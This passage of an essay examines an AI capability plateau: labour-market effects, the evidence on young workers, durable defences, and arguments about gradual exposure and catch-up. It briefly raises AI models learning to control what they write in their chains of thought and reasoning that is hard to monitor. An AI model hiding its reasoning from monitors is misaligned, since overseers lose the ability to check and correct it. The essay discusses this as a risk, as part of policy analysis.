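| Time for demand to fall 40% | Fall per year | Laid off per year | Total layoffs among 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 35% | 350 |
| 2 years | 22.5% | 17.5% | 311 |
| 5 years | 9.7% | 4.7% | 194 |
| 10 years | 5% | None | None |

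The ten-year decline still hurts people outside the occupation. If demand had held steady, employers would have hired 50 people a year to replace those who left. Instead, they hire nobody for ten years, so 500 people who would have got these jobs have to find something else. Most of them will be young, and none will appear in the layoff figures.

### Two arguments for going slowly

Economists have tried to work out whether the speed of such a change matters in itself, even if everyone ends up better off. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, modelled an economy in which a new technology can do some jobs but not others. In the jobs it can do, the wage falls to the cost of using the machine instead:

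wage = (1 + τ)/A

A is the machine's productivity and τ is a tax on using it. As A rises, the wage falls. Workers leave these jobs at a constant rate α, so a share e^(−αt) of them remains after t years.

The rate, α, is very low. It has to be 2.7 percent a year to match how pay changed for Americans in routine jobs after 1985, and 1.8 percent for workers facing competition from Chinese imports. At 2.7 percent, half of the workers are still in the disrupted jobs after 26 years.

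Lehr and Restrepo concluded that the US government should have taxed automation of routine jobs at 7.5 to 10 percent between 1985 and 1995, then slowly phased out the tax. They estimated that automation reduced the welfare of workers in those jobs by 1 to 3 percent, and that the tax would have removed that loss. A 10 percent tax keeps the wage in a disrupted job 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be, which helps workers most in the early years, when few have been able to leave.

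However, they found no gain from slower technical progress. A small tax makes firms give up only those uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, and the government can distribute the revenue. A less productive machine makes every use more expensive for firms and raises no revenue. A plateau in AI capability is slower progress, so in this model the losses of displaced workers are not a reason to want one. The model omits hacking and all other harms that might make a plateau attractive, and a government that will not pass the tax may have only worse options. Still, anyone who supports a plateau to protect workers has to explain why a temporary tax would not be better.

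Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, make a stronger case for slowing down. In their model, displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can't borrow much while they look. Automation lowers their income in the first years, when they are short of money, and most of its benefits come later. Firms ignore this timing because they can wait for a return. They therefore automate faster than is efficient, so even a government that cared nothing about inequality would want to slow them down. The working paper estimated that doing so would raise welfare by 4 percent, with important gains even where social insurance was generous.

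The size of that gain depends on how many displaced workers are short of savings. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated in 2026 that about 6 million Americans, many of them clerical workers, were in jobs highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with losing them. That was only about 4 percent of the workforce, and most people in highly exposed jobs had better than average prospects of adapting.

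*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms may automate too much because each bears only part of the sales lost when laid-off workers spend less. If automating one task costs N competing firms ℓ dollars of sales in total, the firm that automates loses only ℓ/N. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per task would make it account for the rest. With five firms and a loss of $10,000, the tax would be $8,000. But a government would have to observe how much each firm automates, which is hard.

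All three papers recommend slowing the use of technology. In a plateau, the technology would stop improving but firms would keep adopting it, and the faster they closed the adoption gap, the more abrupt the change would be for their workers.

### After the China shock stopped growing

Chinese import competition in the United States grew rapidly from the 1990s and levelled off around 2010, which makes it a test of what happens to workers when a shock stops growing. By 2007, the average worker in an exposed industry had lost the equivalent of half a year's pay compared with workers elsewhere, according to research that Lehr and Restrepo cite.

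In "On the Persistence of the China Shock" (2021), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the following decade and found that in 2019, nine years after the shock levelled off, the most exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes than they would have had without it. About 86 percent of the lost factory employment showed up as a fall in the share of people with any job. Few of the people affected had moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40.

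A later paper, "Places versus People" (2025), used more detailed records and found that the number of jobs in these areas recovered after 2010. But the new jobs were mostly outside manufacturing, often in lower-paid services such as shops and hospitals. They went largely to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit.

This makes it seem less likely that workers would catch up during a plateau of a year or two. AI may be easier on them than Chinese imports were, because office jobs are concentrated in large cities with many other employers, while a furniture town could lose its main industry. But it may also be harder on them, because it could affect many office occupations at the same time. The workers that Lehr and Restrepo counted as disrupted by Chinese imports made up only 1.6 percent of the American workforce, so most employers were still hiring as usual.

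### Young workers since 2022

The most closely watched evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

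Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

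The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Departures also fell, at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. So far, exposed occupations look more like the ten-year decline in the example than the two-year one. The drop in hiring also helps explain why the young are affected first. Everyone leaves the 22-to-25 age group within four years, so fewer hires soon shrink it, whereas most workers aged 45 took their jobs long ago.

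A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt the young most, so the age pattern alone does not show that AI is the cause. Differences by type of AI use are stronger evidence. Using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work on tasks with it.

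Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, and employers may be reluctant to hire beginners they can't train in person. The next table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this and other differences. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors.

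| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Remote work accounts for only about a seventh of the gap. Education is a more serious problem, since adjusting for it halves the estimate and leaves a range that includes zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because the jobs AI does best are largely graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree, which is some evidence against a purely graduate slump. But they don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They acknowledge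 that exposed and unexposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially in the pandemic, and that the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

The timing also raises doubt about AI's role. Young people's position in exposed jobs began to worsen soon after ChatGPT appeared, when few American firms used AI, so AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap since 2025 than of the decline in the first year or so.

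In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) thought 2026 might be the first year when AI use was common enough to show up in graduates' unemployment. They used the official American household survey to compare June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result. They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available.

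These results may conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café isn't counted in an exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect.

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time. Because the study identifies which workers used AI, it is better evidence about cause than a comparison of occupations. But its data end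 in 2024, before capable agents, and a study of employed people provides little evidence about people whom employers never hired.

Newer European results also mostly suggest that firms are adjusting through hiring. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. An interview with Bertheau (2026), *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?*, gives the falls as 28.3 percent in the most exposed jobs and 7.5 percent in the least. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment was not significantly different at firms that used AI heavily.

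In Germany, the ifo Institute reported in November that full-time employment of 20-to-24-year-olds in highly exposed jobs had fallen by 14 percent since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares this with a study of all 27 member states by Eurofound, an EU agency, which found no disproportionate effect on young people. Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for people aged 15 to 29 and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall. Eurofound's broad age group could hide a problem among people in their early twenties, while the decline ifo found could partly reflect there being fewer young Germans or their studying for longer.

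Other American studies disagree about whether AI has affected employment. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear sign of an effect in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites one study that found employment gains in sectors exposed to AI up to 2024 and another that found fewer early-career hires, though some of that decline may have begun before ChatGPT. There is also an early hint of layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs in California. The safest reading is that AI has not yet caused widespread job losses but may well have made some first jobs harder to get.

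### How much office work existing models could do

Small effects so far don't show how many jobs existing models could eventually replace. Two Anthropic researchers and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel disagreed about this in 2025. In an interview with Patel, Trenton Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, we should expect office tasks to be automated within five years, and Sholto Douglas agreed. They argued that office salaries are worth so much that it would be worthwhile for companies to collect data on every kind of task and train models on each, even one task at a time.

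In an essay that June, Patel (2025) replied that if progress stopped then, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. He thought the main obstacle was that models do not learn on the job, so he still paid a person to do work that a model could technically do. An editor notices what an audience likes and gets better over six months, while a model loses what it learned about Patel's preferences when the session ends.

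Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also doubted that mass automation of office work would happen without further progress. But he thought some simple extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that in most useful work, models failed for other reasons, such as getting confused in long tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about what a stall means. Bricken and Douglas imagined that researchers had run out of new methods but could still train models on new data. The resulting models would be better at accounting or insurance claims than earlier ones, so capability would still be rising in those fields. If a plateau meant no better models of any kind, their argument would be much weaker. A stall in general progress could also make specialised training more attractive, because a law firm has little reason to spend months adapting a model to its contracts if a general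 model released a few months later will do the job better.

Bricken also referred to tasks, whereas Patel referred to jobs and accepted that AI would take over many tasks. Patel's estimate applied to the models of mid-2025, and the best ECI score has since risen by about 27 points, so the share for today's models is probably higher. He still held his view about learning at the end of 2025. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the companies that build practice environments to teach models how to use a browser or Excel. He argued that nobody would need to build in skills this way if models were close to learning as people do. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical about several of these obstacles.

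Even Patel's lower estimate could mean many layoffs. If office employment fell by 25 percent over five years, it would fall by 5.6 percent a year, only slightly more than the 5 percent who leave in the example. But many people who leave one office occupation move to another, and they could not all do so if every office occupation were shrinking. If people left only by retiring, after 40 years of work, about 2.5 percent would leave each year and employers would have to lay off another 3 percent.

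### Jobs during a plateau

Job losses would continue after capability stopped rising, because firms would still be working out how to use the models they had. Suppose existing models could replace 40 percent of the 1,000 workers in the earlier example, and employers closed a fixed share, k, of the remaining gap each year, as in the simple model of the overhang. With k at 0.25, near the top of the range that surveys of basic use imply, employers would lay off about 76 people over four years, and departures alone would then account for the remaining cuts. With k at 0.5, they would lay off about 182.

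Faster adaptation can therefore shrink the overhang but increase layoffs. In an earlier calculation, raising k to 1.5 during a one-year plateau reduced the overhang left after a catch-up jump. If employers kept up that speed here, they would lay off almost 300 of the 1,000 workers, nearly as many as when demand falls over two years.

In this calculation layoffs are highest in the first year, but they might actually rise for some time after a plateau began. Most American firms that use AI use it only to assist their workers, and they would have to reorganise before they could manage with fewer people. If most firms finished reorganising two years into a plateau, the layoffs would come then, and people might blame a new model for job losses caused by an older one. Executives themselves forecast much smaller job cuts of 0.7 percent over three years, which ordinary departures would easily cover.

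A plateau might also lead some employers to start hiring beginners again. If a firm has left junior posts empty because it expects next year's model to do the work, a plateau would remove that reason. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is for firms to hold posts open for this reason.

A plateau would most clearly benefit people choosing what to learn. Suppose retraining costs $30,000, including lost pay, and raises a worker's income by $10,000 a year until AI takes over the new job too. If the chance of that is 50 percent a year, the higher pay lasts two years on average and brings in $20,000, so retraining loses money. If the chance is 25 percent, it lasts four years on average and brings in $40,000. A plateau would make the second case more likely, which could persuade people to retrain who would otherwise be wise not to. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites a similar result, in which the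 best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new ones choose their occupations knowing what machines can do.

But a plateau might weaken the pressure to change jobs. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, wages in disrupted jobs stop falling once the technology stops improving, so workers have less reason to leave than if wages kept falling. Even at the rate they estimated for routine jobs, only about 5 percent of workers would leave in two years. Their work also suggests that advance warning could help, because people who know a reform is coming can save and change jobs before it arrives. With AI, workers would have to guess which jobs the next models will affect.

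Workers who retrain during a plateau would have to guess how long it will last. A clerk who starts a three-year nursing degree on the first day of a two-year plateau will graduate a year after it ends.

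## What happens when progress resumes

A nursing degree earned during a plateau keeps its value only if the models that end the plateau can't do most of a nurse's work. Defences can lose their value too. A hospital could spend two years improving its security and then find that the next model can bypass half of those defences, so what people build during a plateau matters as well as how fast they build it.

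### Three kinds of adaptation

Some adaptations protect people only against one model's abilities. Suppose the hospital has patched every flaw that the best current model can find in its booking system. It can then worry less about attackers who have that model or a weaker one. The patches will keep working after a stronger model is released, but that model may find more flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox.

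Other adaptations keep working however capable the next model is. Programs written in older languages such as C can read or write memory they shouldn't, and attackers have long used these errors to take control of computers. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. After Google began writing new Android code in memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Even a more capable attacker can't exploit errors that have been eliminated, though memory-safe code can still contain other flaws, such as a bug that shows one patient another's records. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that AI agents could also rewrite old programs in these languages. He added that most of the controls frontier AI requires, such as access limits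 and continuous monitoring, are already standard in cybersecurity.

Backups let an organisation recover no matter how an attacker got in, provided the attacker can't reach them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped almost all of the roughly 150 servers that held the shipping company Maersk's user accounts. Maersk rebuilt its network from one server in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 percent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had gone after their backups, and 57 percent of those attempts succeeded. An offline backup should survive a jump in AI capability much better than one connected to the organisation's network.

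Fast updates let an organisation install whatever fixes the next model makes necessary. But they can also spread faults quickly. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In biology, Toner suggests a universal flu vaccine and antivirals that work against many viruses, which would be useful whichever virus an attacker chose.

Income support doesn't require anyone to guess which jobs the next models will affect. Long before the pandemic, Germany had a scheme that topped up the pay of workers whose employers had cut their hours, and almost six million people were on it in April 2020. In the United States, Congress settled on a flat $600 a week in extra unemployment benefit partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's lost pay. Even a well-prepared scheme could run short of money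 if it depended on payroll taxes and a jump in AI capability cut pay across the economy.

An adaptation can also leave people worse off if they drop other protections because of it and a new model then defeats it. Banks adopted voice recognition for telephone customers, and HSBC said in 2021 that its system had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI copy of his voice. By then, a bank that had replaced its security questions with voice recognition would have been easier to rob than before. Similarly, a developer that relies on reading its models' chains of thought could be worse off once the models learn to control what they write there.

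In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) roughly estimates how much the benefit of a pause depends on whether safety research still applies to later models. In his scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, cuts that risk to 15 percent if everything researchers learn still applies to later models, but only to about 31 percent if half of what they learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The inputs are guesses, so the comparison is more informative than the percentages. The scenario also assumes that developers resume at their old pace and don't try to catch up.

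### The case for gradual exposure

During a plateau, people stop meeting new capabilities a little at a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that gradual exposure was the best way to prepare for AI that is generally smarter than people. The argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* has roughly four steps:

1. A gradual transition is safer than a sudden one, because people, governments and the economy need time to adjust.
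2. Nobody can plan the adjustment well in advance, since most expert predictions about AI have been wrong.
3. People learn what AI does by using it, and mistakes cost less while it is fairly weak.
4. Developers should therefore release a series of gradually stronger systems, which reduces the number of situations where society has "one shot to get it right".

The third step is the most doubtful, because experience with a weak system helps only if a stronger one fails in similar ways. Over the years, people learned to spot phishing emails by their bad spelling, but that doesn't help against a model that spells perfectly.

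Altman wrote that OpenAI would change its release plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber abilities fit that condition. Altman also thought developers might need to slow down at critical moments to give society time to adapt, even if alignment didn't require it. So his argument is compatible with a plateau, but not with a big jump when the plateau ends. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* called for an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, so that society's defences could keep up. But it also set the goal of building an automated AI researcher, which could make gradual progress much harder to maintain.

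The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended a narrower form of exposure in 2023. His organisation then included the team that became METR, and he wanted it to publish more about what language models and agents could do, even if this attracted more investment in AI. He reasoned as follows:

1. Developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and governments respond mainly to capabilities they can see.
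2. Publishing test results mostly informs outsiders, because the people driving progress already know what the models can do.
3. If the results do speed up AI, part of the gain is temporary, because developers use up the easy improvements sooner. Christiano guessed that speeding progress up by one day now would slow it by half a day later, and considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable.
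4. Time is more valuable later, when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones. He guessed that a day would then be worth about two of today's for technical safety work.

On the last two guesses, speeding up AI roughly breaks even, because people lose one day now and gain half a day worth twice as much, so Christiano was ambivalent about acceleration. But he thought the benefits of better information were perhaps five to ten times the harm from the acceleration it caused, though he called this a wild guess.

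Meserole's testimony supports Christiano's first step but also shows that publishing the evidence isn't enough if nobody has the job of acting on it. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best models would score 87 percent on a demanding programming benchmark by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93. The forecast was public and roughly right, yet the cyber abilities of the 2026 models still surprised policymakers.

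Another of Christiano's reasons was that agents would work in steps people could read, which he expected to make them unusually safe. This reason is much weaker now, because developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has admitted that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. But his case for sharing test results doesn't depend on it. He also thought that if existing models could already transform the world with better software around them, the priority should be to notice this and slow further progress. That is close to the case for a plateau when the deployment overhang is large.

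Christiano's calculation can be reversed for a plateau, as an illustration. A plateau of T years gives people T extra years with today's models. If developers then recover a share r of the missed progress, people lose rT years with the stronger models that come later. If a year at that stage is worth v of today's years, the net gain is

T(1 − rv)

This is positive only if r is less than 1/v. Christiano guessed that v is 2, which would make a plateau worthwhile only if developers recover less than half of the missed progress.

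### Whether deployment speeds up the frontier

The main objection to gradual exposure is that wide use of AI helps developers build the next model. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that better AI brings in revenue, investors, skilled staff and data, and that AI tools speed up the research itself. Releasing models so that society can adapt may therefore leave it less time to do so.

Christiano replied that the most enthusiastic developers were already expanding fast enough to run into shortages of chips and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm would have little effect. This argument is only partly convincing now. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI could rapidly increase their share of the world's AI computing power over the next few years. A developer with more revenue could still outbid other users for scarce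 chips.

Another reply is that some benefits of deployment don't require a public release. Safety research, for example, only requires that researchers have access to the new model. But AI Impacts thought that preparing society would largely require wide deployment, though frightening demonstrations could partly substitute for it. A demonstration might persuade a bank to stop trusting voices on the telephone, but it wouldn't teach the bank's staff to work with an AI agent.

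Governments could also try to separate deployment from progress. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of it, for example into running existing models and building new uses for them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists as an option a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. Deployment could not then speed up the frontier directly, but companies could spend the revenue on a larger training run when the pause ended. These rules could therefore make a plateau more useful while also increasing the jump in capability that follows it.

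### How sharp the resumption would be

AI Impacts identified two conditions for a sharp jump after a limit on training. First, the limit has to end suddenly, or developers have to get around it. Second, developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

Gan's scenario shows how partial catch-up could happen. The stock of chips doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year. If developers stop for a year at the start, they resume with twice the capacity they had. By Gan's formula, they then complete the 18 months of progress in about 11 months and finish five months late rather than twelve. They recover 56 percent of the delay, slightly more than the break-even share when later time is worth twice as much.

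Gan found that faster progress after a pause isn't always more dangerous. A year-long pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learned nothing during it, because people would spend less time with each dangerous model that followed. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the risk. But this calculation assumes that a given step in capability is equally dangerous at any speed, which is hard to accept if people need time to adapt, since a hospital with 11 months to prepare can do less than one with 18.

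A sudden end is a particular danger if the plateau depends on an agreement between rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country that starts six months behind and secretly breaks an agreement to pause. If it broke the agreement at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After two years it would need less than six months, because both countries would have kept adding chips. In this example the agreement is sustainable for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone using such a pause to prepare can expect the agreement to become more fragile with time.

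The historical evidence points the other way, since AI Impacts found no good example of a technology that caught up fully after an outside interruption. In 1974, scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. The next year, the Asilomar conference replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Safety regulation also raised the cost of building nuclear power plants. Advocates of deregulation hope to return to 1960s prices, perhaps a tenfold fall, but nobody expects the millionfold fall that the old trend would imply. Readers suggested the American navy between the world wars as a counterexample, but AI Impacts replied that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation.

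These precedents suggest that a pause can leave lasting rules, which would limit the jump and preserve some of the adaptation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of chips. A comment on the AI Impacts analysis argued that most technologies advance through research into the technology itself, whereas AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. But developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, so extra chips would not fully replace the missed experience. A partial catch-up therefore seems more likely than a full return to trend or no catch-up.

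If progress resumed at its old pace, organisations could keep adapting much as before, and a list of patched flaws would stay useful for a while. If it resumed sharply, protections that work against any model would be more useful, because there would be little time to replace the others.

A plateau could also help the next model reach users faster. The web spread rapidly in the 1990s because computers and modems were already in place, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Similarly, firms that connected AI to their records and payments during a plateau could switch to the next model in a day, before anyone had worked out which of their checks it can defeat.

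### Zero-Covid and the year 2000 problem

China's response to Covid-19 shows the danger of wasting a delay. Strict controls largely kept the virus out for two years after the first outbreak. But Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the controls only hid the problem, because China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few old people took them. When the government dropped most controls in December 2022, a wave of deaths followed. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million.

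The failure was more in distribution than in science. A study in Hong Kong by Martina McMenamin and colleagues found that three doses of the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac protected older people from severe illness about as well as three doses of a Western mRNA vaccine. But in November 2022 only about 40 percent of Chinese people over 80 had received a third dose. This strengthens Ee and Kraprayoon's case for getting defensive tools to hospitals and utilities instead of assuming they will spread by themselves.

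Even so, the time had some value. Xiao's central estimate is that the wave killed about one in 750 people in China, while Covid had killed about one in 300 Americans by the end of 2022. Similarly, an AI plateau might reduce harm even if people used it badly.

The comparison with Covid in China fits managed access better than a plateau. Most people in China had no immunity from infection because they had never caught the virus, whereas people would keep using and being exposed to existing AI models throughout a plateau. The comparison is also too optimistic in one way, because vaccines designed for the virus of 2020 still prevented most severe illness in 2022, but a jump in capability could produce models that defeat defences designed for their predecessors.

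Preparation for the year 2000 went much better. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer had warned about this in 1971, but most of the repair work came in the late 1990s, when the date was close. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the repairs between 1995 and 2001.

Very little went seriously wrong in January 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. But they may have benefited from repairs that large software suppliers made for everyone, so it is hard to say how much harm the work prevented. The episode is better evidence that a fixed date gets people to act than that their preparations work.

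Some of the Y2K repairs were temporary. To save work, many programmers told computers to treat the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In January 2020 New Scientist reported that parking meters and cash registers had failed as a result.

Unlike the year 2000 computer problem, whose date and type of error were known in advance, an AI plateau would end at an unknown time, and nobody would know exactly what the next models would be able to do. Governments and developers could give defenders some dates to prepare for. AI Impacts suggested raising a limit on training gradually, and if a government published the steps in advance, defenders would have a deadline for each one. A developer could also announce months ahead when it would release a restricted model to the public.

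### When a plateau would soften a jump

A plateau is more likely to soften the next jump if developers recover only a small part of the missed progress and people use the time to build protections that don't depend on the current models. The table lists signs that would help show whether this was happening.

| Condition | Encouraging sign | Worrying sign |
|---|---|---|
| Developers recover only part of the missed progress | They stop adding chips for training, or a limit rises in published steps | They stockpile chips and prepare large training runs |
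| Defences work against any model | More critical code is memory-safe, and organisations can restore their systems from offline backups | Organisations measure progress only by the number of flaws patched |
| Adopters keep other safeguards | A hospital can still treat patients with its AI switched off | Firms remove human checks because the current model rarely fails |
| New models reach important systems gradually | Adopters test each new model before switching to it | Systems move to the newest model automatically |
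| Weakly defended organisations catch up too | Small hospitals and water utilities install patches within days | Only large firms get faster |

The first row could matter more than all the others because, in the simple model of the overhang, a full catch-up after a two-year plateau would leave a wider gap than steady progress would. It is also the hardest to judge in advance, since a company can buy chips for customers and later use them for training.

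Researchers could test how well defences last without waiting for a plateau. Each time a developer restricts access to a new model, testers could run it against two copies of the same 100 hospital systems, one as they were a year earlier and one with every defence added since. Suppose the new model broke into 60 of the old copies. If it broke into only 15 of the updated ones, the year's defences would still be stopping three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it broke into 55, defences built against earlier models would be doing little to stop the new one.
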